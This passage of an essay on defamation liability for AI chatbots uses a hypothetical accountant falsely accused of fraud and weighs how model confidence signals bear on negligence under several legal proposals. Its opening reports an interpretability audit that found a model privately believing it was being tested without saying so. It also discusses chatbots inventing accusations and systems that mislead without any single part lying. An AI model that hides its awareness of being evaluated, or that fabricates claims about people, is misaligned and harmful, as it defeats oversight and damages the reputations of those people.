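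*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they corroborated their findings with independent methods.

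In the accountant's case, such a tool might produce the sentence "The model is inventing a conviction." Jurors would find that far more persuasive than a score of 0.30, and might treat it as a confession. But another model would have written it, and that model's training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic can use such a sentence as a reason to look further, and would waste some effort if it were wrong, but a jury that relied on it could find someone liable for a lie that never happened.

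## What could confidence be used for if it is not belief?

An engineer who saw the sentence "The model is inventing a conviction" before the answer reached the client could hold the answer back and check the court record, without deciding whether the model believed anything. Several proposals about AI liability similarly focus on what people should have done about a machine that makes things up, though they differ in how much they use its internal states.

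### Judging the people behind the machine

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, establish fault without relying on an AI program's mental states. They assume that current AI programs have no intentions, so it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot acted with actual malice. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The companies behind it would have to choose training text carefully, filter out harmful answers, test the model and fix problems as they appear. They would also have to warn users when an answer is especially likely to be false, or would be especially harmful if it were, though a warning would not make up for careless design.

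The accountant would then have to show that a reasonable company would have designed its chatbot differently. A confidence signal could be part of that better design, since a company would struggle to warn users about the chatbot's riskiest answers without a way to identify them.

The proposal is more controversial for public figures. Where a human speaker would be liable only for a knowing or reckless falsehood, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people behind the AI acted reasonably. Starbuck would not have to prove that anyone at Google had a guilty state of mind. They argue that the law requires this proof mainly to protect human liberty, because people who fear lawsuits keep quiet, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued.

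But lawsuits can make AI companies too cautious. Volokh argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that AI output deserves as much constitutional protection as a newspaper's, partly because readers benefit from it. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on the same blog, he warns that companies facing negligence claims would limit what their models say about named people. Software probably can't reliably tell a public official from a private person, so the models' answers about both would become milder. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* describes how a company could do this by training its model to say only positive things about people. That is much easier than making the model accurate, but it would hide real wrongdoing by public figures.

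Ayres and Balkin reply that a human who defames someone with actual malice gets no protection just because listeners wanted to hear the statement. That is true, but the Court in *Sullivan* worried that speakers would also withhold true statements. Volokh therefore has the stronger argument in the case of the elected treasurer. The dispute matters less for the private accountant, because both sides would let her sue for negligence.

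### After a complaint, and before one

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, considers companies that have received a complaint and companies that have not. Once the accountant sends in her certificate, somebody on the staff knows that the accusation is false. Volokh proposes that the staff then add the accusation to a list, and that a filter check each new answer against the list before the user sees it. The filter would block some harmless mentions of her and miss some reworded accusations, but the company would only have to take reasonable steps. If the company claimed that even this was impractical, Volokh would require it to prove the claim. He would not require the company to investigate when a credible source had made the accusation and the accountant merely disputed it.

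This procedure doesn't use the model's confidence. A company that holds the certificate doesn't need a probe to learn that the accusation is false.

Most people can't complain about an accusation until someone has seen it, so Volokh also asks whether a better design would have prevented the accusation. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he describes asking GPT-4 for American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. The answer included a professor described as having faced allegations of plagiarism but no conviction. When he asked for more detail, GPT-4 produced an apology and a statement that there had been no such allegations. He suggests that the program could recheck its answers automatically, at least when they seem to allege misconduct.

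Such a recheck is a simple confidence measure, because a second answer that contradicts the first is a reason to doubt both. It costs money and keeps the user waiting, so it makes sense to use it only on accusations. The company would also have to test it on true accusations, because a model might withdraw those as readily as false ones.

Volokh adds that a company's failure to consider a risk can be evidence of negligence. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covered hate speech and advice on self-harm, but he found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation.

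In a review of Volokh's article for Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, the law professor John Goldberg agrees with most of it but expects plaintiffs to have a harder time than Volokh does. Someone who lost a job because an employer read a chatbot's false answer would have a strong claim. Someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot makes false accusations about her, but can't find out who else has read them, would struggle to prove that the accusations harmed her. A prominent disclaimer might make judges more sceptical still. Goldberg also thinks Congress may protect AI companies, as it protected internet companies from liability for what their users post. He worries more about too little liability than too much.

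The accountant would have a stronger case if a client hired someone else because of the chatbot's answer. If she can't find such a client, confidence readings won't help her, even if they clearly show that the company was careless. To find one, she would need the company's records of who received the answer.

### What the system could have recognised

Evans and colleagues propose judging an AI system's statement itself, regardless of why the system made it. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgment takes into account the information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the subject, and the subject's standards of evidence.

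They have practical reasons for not requiring honesty instead. A developer that wanted its system to lie could build one whose beliefs nobody could identify. A large system might also mislead people without any single part saying something it disbelieved, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely believes what her colleagues know to be false.

The accusation against the accountant would probably count as negligent, because the chatbot had little more than a name on which to base its report of a conviction. An evaluator could judge this without settling what the chatbot believed. The evaluator could put the same question to rival models, without needing access to any model's activations. If most replied that they had no information about her, that would be good evidence that a system of the time could have recognised the problem. The standard could also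 rise as models improved, so an excusable error in one year might be negligent a few years later.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats an AI system's features as evidence about the people who built it. It uses the system's goals as evidence of what the builders intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. Confidence scores and logged warnings could therefore show what a reasonable company with the same system would have foreseen.

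Mukherjee and Chang rely on *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few of their competitors had radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held that this was no excuse, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI developer that ignores its own warnings is in a worse position than the tug owners, who never received any. The case also limits how far a company as large as OpenAI can protect itself by pointing to an industry standard that it sets, and how much any company gains by choosing not to measure.

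However, the comparison works only if the signal is reliable. A tug owner would not be careless for ignoring a radio that picked up mostly noise, and a truth probe that nobody has tested on accusations against private people may be no more reliable than that radio. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should be responsible for knowing the risks that appear in their training data. If courts extended this from general risks to individual facts, a company would count as knowing almost everything on the internet, even though the *Times* did not count as knowing what was in its own files.

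In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay want courts to treat some AI conduct as intentional without deciding whether machines have minds. They point out that the law often ignores private intentions. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because he had appeared serious. Gervais and Nay would consider how independently a system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting is. Responsibility would still fall on the people and companies that build, deploy or use the system.

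In a test of persistence, an AI agent was asked to set up a server while files, permissions and settings kept failing. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. An accusation that appears in four of ten runs shows no comparable persistence. Reliance is more relevant to the accountant's case. If the company displayed "95% confident" beside the answer, it would be encouraging the client to trust the accusation, and the number would count against the company. The company could also be hurt if it couldn't explain the answer, because Gervais and Nay would let courts draw unfavourable conclusions when a company controls a system but can't account for what it did.

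| Proposal | What the accountant would try to show | Role of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | A reasonable company would have designed the chatbot differently | A tool that a careful designer might use |
| Volokh, after a complaint | Staff knew the accusation was false and took no reasonable steps to block it | None |
| Volokh, before a complaint | A feasible design would have prevented the accusation | A way to choose which answers to recheck |
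| Evans and colleagues | An AI system of the time could have recognised that the accusation was likely to be false | Possible evidence of what the system could recognise |
| Gervais and Nay | The law should treat the chatbot's conduct as intentional and hold the company responsible | Small, unless the company displays it and users rely on it |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The company's own system gave it reason to foresee the falsehood | Evidence of what the company could foresee |

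None of these proposals requires the model's confidence to be a belief. Where confidence matters, it is mostly evidence of what the company could have detected and prevented, which depends on how well the signal works and how burdensome it is to act on.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 accusations against named people and finds that 100 are false. It then flags every accusation that scores below a chosen threshold on some confidence signal. These figures are invented.

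| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 150 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 750 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If an employee checks each flagged accusation against court records before the user sees it, 220 checks stop 70 falsehoods, or about one for every three checks. Checking 220 accusations chosen at random would stop only about 22. This result does not depend on whether the signal is a probe score, a token probability or the agreement between repeated runs.

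To decide whether the company was careless not to do this, a court could use a formula that Judge Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if the burden $B$ of a precaution is less than the probability $P$ of the harm multiplied by its size $L$:

$$B<P\times L.$$

Suppose a check costs $20 and is always accurate. Checking the 220 flagged accusations costs $4,400, or about $63 per falsehood stopped. Checking the other 780 would cost another $15,600 and stop 30 more falsehoods, at $520 each. Without any signal, the company could only check everything or a random sample, at an average of $200 per falsehood.

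| Average harm from a false accusation | Reasonable precaution without the signal | Reasonable precaution with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $63 | No checks | No checks |
| $63 to $200 | No checks | Check the flagged accusations |
| $200 to $520 | Check everything | Check the flagged accusations |
| More than $520 | Check everything | Check everything |

The signal can therefore make it reasonable to take a precaution that would otherwise be too expensive. It can also save the company money by letting it skip checks on accusations that are probably true. But a false report of a fraud conviction could easily cost an accountant far more than $520 in lost work. If losses that large are typical, the company should check every criminal accusation, and a confidence signal would at most help it decide which to check first.

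The calculation also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 accusations were false and the signal worked equally well, it would flag 7 false accusations and 165 true ones. Stopping each false accusation would take about 25 checks and cost about $490. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, a signal of the same quality becomes less useful, though there is also less harm to prevent.

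A company could avoid checking flagged answers by withholding them all. In the original test, it would withhold 150 true accusations to stop 70 false ones, and some clients might hire people who had committed fraud. It would be more sensible for the chatbot to say that it can't confirm anything about the person's record and direct the client to the court's website.

Figures like these would give the accountant the evidence about precautions that Walters failed to offer. She would also have to show that the precaution would have helped her. If the accusation against her was among the 30% of false ones that scored above the threshold, checking the flagged accusations would not have stopped it. She would use the 0.30 reading for the sentence about her to show that a reasonable system would have flagged it, which is much easier to establish than that the chatbot disbelieved it.

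### Confidence as a defence

The company might try to use the same test to defend itself when the signal had not flagged an accusation. In the example, 750 of the 780 unflagged accusations are true, so the company could say that its system had not flagged the sentence and that 96% of unflagged accusations are true.

Whether 96% is high enough depends on the harm at stake. By Hand's formula, if a check costs $c$ and a false accusation causes harm $H$, the company should check whenever its calibrated confidence is below

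$$1-\frac{c}{H}.$$

If a check costs $20 and a false accusation does $2,000 of harm on average, the check is worth making whenever confidence is below 99%. A company that was justifiably 96% confident in an accusation would still be careless to let it through unchecked. For a date in an answer about a film, where a mistake does less harm, 96% might be more than enough.

The model's confidence also doesn't supply grounds for the accusation. An editor accused of carelessness can produce the court record she relied on. If the chatbot had retrieved such a record, the company would produce it too, and the confidence score would add little to the company's defence.

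Another reason to treat high confidence more sceptically than low confidence is that the company chose the training and could have inflated the number. It has no similar reason to produce a low score, so a low score can still be wrong but is unlikely to be deliberate. The law of evidence similarly treats people's statements as more reliable when they go against their own interests.

The company might instead argue that its chatbot is more careful than people. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a test, proposed by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, that would treat an AI as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. If the comparison included everyone who repeats office gossip, a chatbot might easily pass even after making an accusation that a $20 check would have prevented.

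High confidence would help the company most as part of a wider record of care. If the company had tested the signal on accusations against private people, set the threshold with the likely harm in mind, and checked everything the signal flagged, it would have a respectable answer to a negligence claim over a false accusation that still got through. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says that a detailed audit trail can help show good-faith efforts, and that human review of answers about crime can show diligence. The defence would then rest on what the staff did, which they could explain in court.

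### May the client rely on a hedged answer?

There is also a moral question about the client, separate from what the company owes the accountant. Suppose the chatbot had told the client, "There is about a 15% chance that a court convicted the accountant of fraud, but I have no source for this," and that the 15% is calibrated.

The client could rely on that figure much as she relies on a forecast of rain. A forecast can be useful even though the weather model believes nothing, as long as the model has a good record on similar cases and she uses the number for a decision it can support. A 15% chance of fraud is a good reason to spend a few minutes searching court records, but not to tell a friend that the accountant is a criminal, since at 15% the accountant is probably innocent.

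Calibration also makes a hedge more useful than a standard disclaimer. A notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes" appears with both an answer about the capital of France and the accusation of fraud, so it doesn't help the client decide which to check. The notice doesn't settle the accountant's claim either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that such notices don't protect companies from libel claims, and the accountant never agreed to the chatbot's terms of use.

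Even a perfectly calibrated hedge can harm the accountant. If the client is choosing among five accountants and hears about a possible fraud conviction for only one, it is easiest to drop that one without searching any records. Evans and colleagues help explain the problem by distinguishing a precise probability, stated firmly, from an unconfident statement. The first suggests that the speaker has already weighed the evidence and that there is little point in looking further, while the second encourages the listener to consult other sources. Saying "I have no information about her record" would serve the client better than giving the 15% figure, and would be fairer to the accountant.

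The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers the argument that AI companies deserve immunity because their programs offer only a first attempt at research for users to build on. According to Goldberg's review, Volokh rejects a legal privilege based on this idea because many users won't be that cautious with the answers. Ayres and Balkin think users should take reasonable steps to verify damaging claims before passing them on, but might one day reasonably rely on models that rarely invent facts. Even then, the client would need to know how often the chatbot invents facts about people like the accountant.

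### Blame without belief

The accountant may well feel angry at the chatbot. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference others show us. We resent someone who steps on our hand out of contempt more than someone who does it by accident, even if it hurts just as much. If the chatbot had no beliefs about the accountant and no attitude toward her, resenting it would be misplaced, as it would be to resent a faulty smoke alarm.

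We can still call a model a bad chatbot, because judging how well something does its job doesn't require it to have a mind. A model that says "I don't know" at the right times is better than one that guesses. Developers can also penalise a model for false accusations during training, which makes them less likely. This resembles punishment in its effects, but developers correct spam filters in much the same way without anyone thinking the filters deserve it.

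Having a belief would bring the chatbot closer to deserving blame, but would not be enough by itself. Suppose it had searched the court records, found nothing and knowingly made the false accusation anyway. To blame it as we blame the neighbour who invented the story after a quarrel over parking, we would also have to think that it could understand what the accusation would do to the accountant and could have held back for that reason. Calibration is not evidence of either ability, since a weather model can be perfectly calibrated without having either.

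Blaming the chatbot could also distract from the people who chose how it works. Gervais and Nay warn that when the law treats AI behaviour as having no legal significance, everyone involved can use the machine's independence as an excuse. Moral blame that stopped at the chatbot would have the same effect. Gervais and Nay therefore separate whether a system is a moral agent from who must answer for what it does. The accountant can ask the company why nobody checked without first deciding whether the chatbot is a moral agent.
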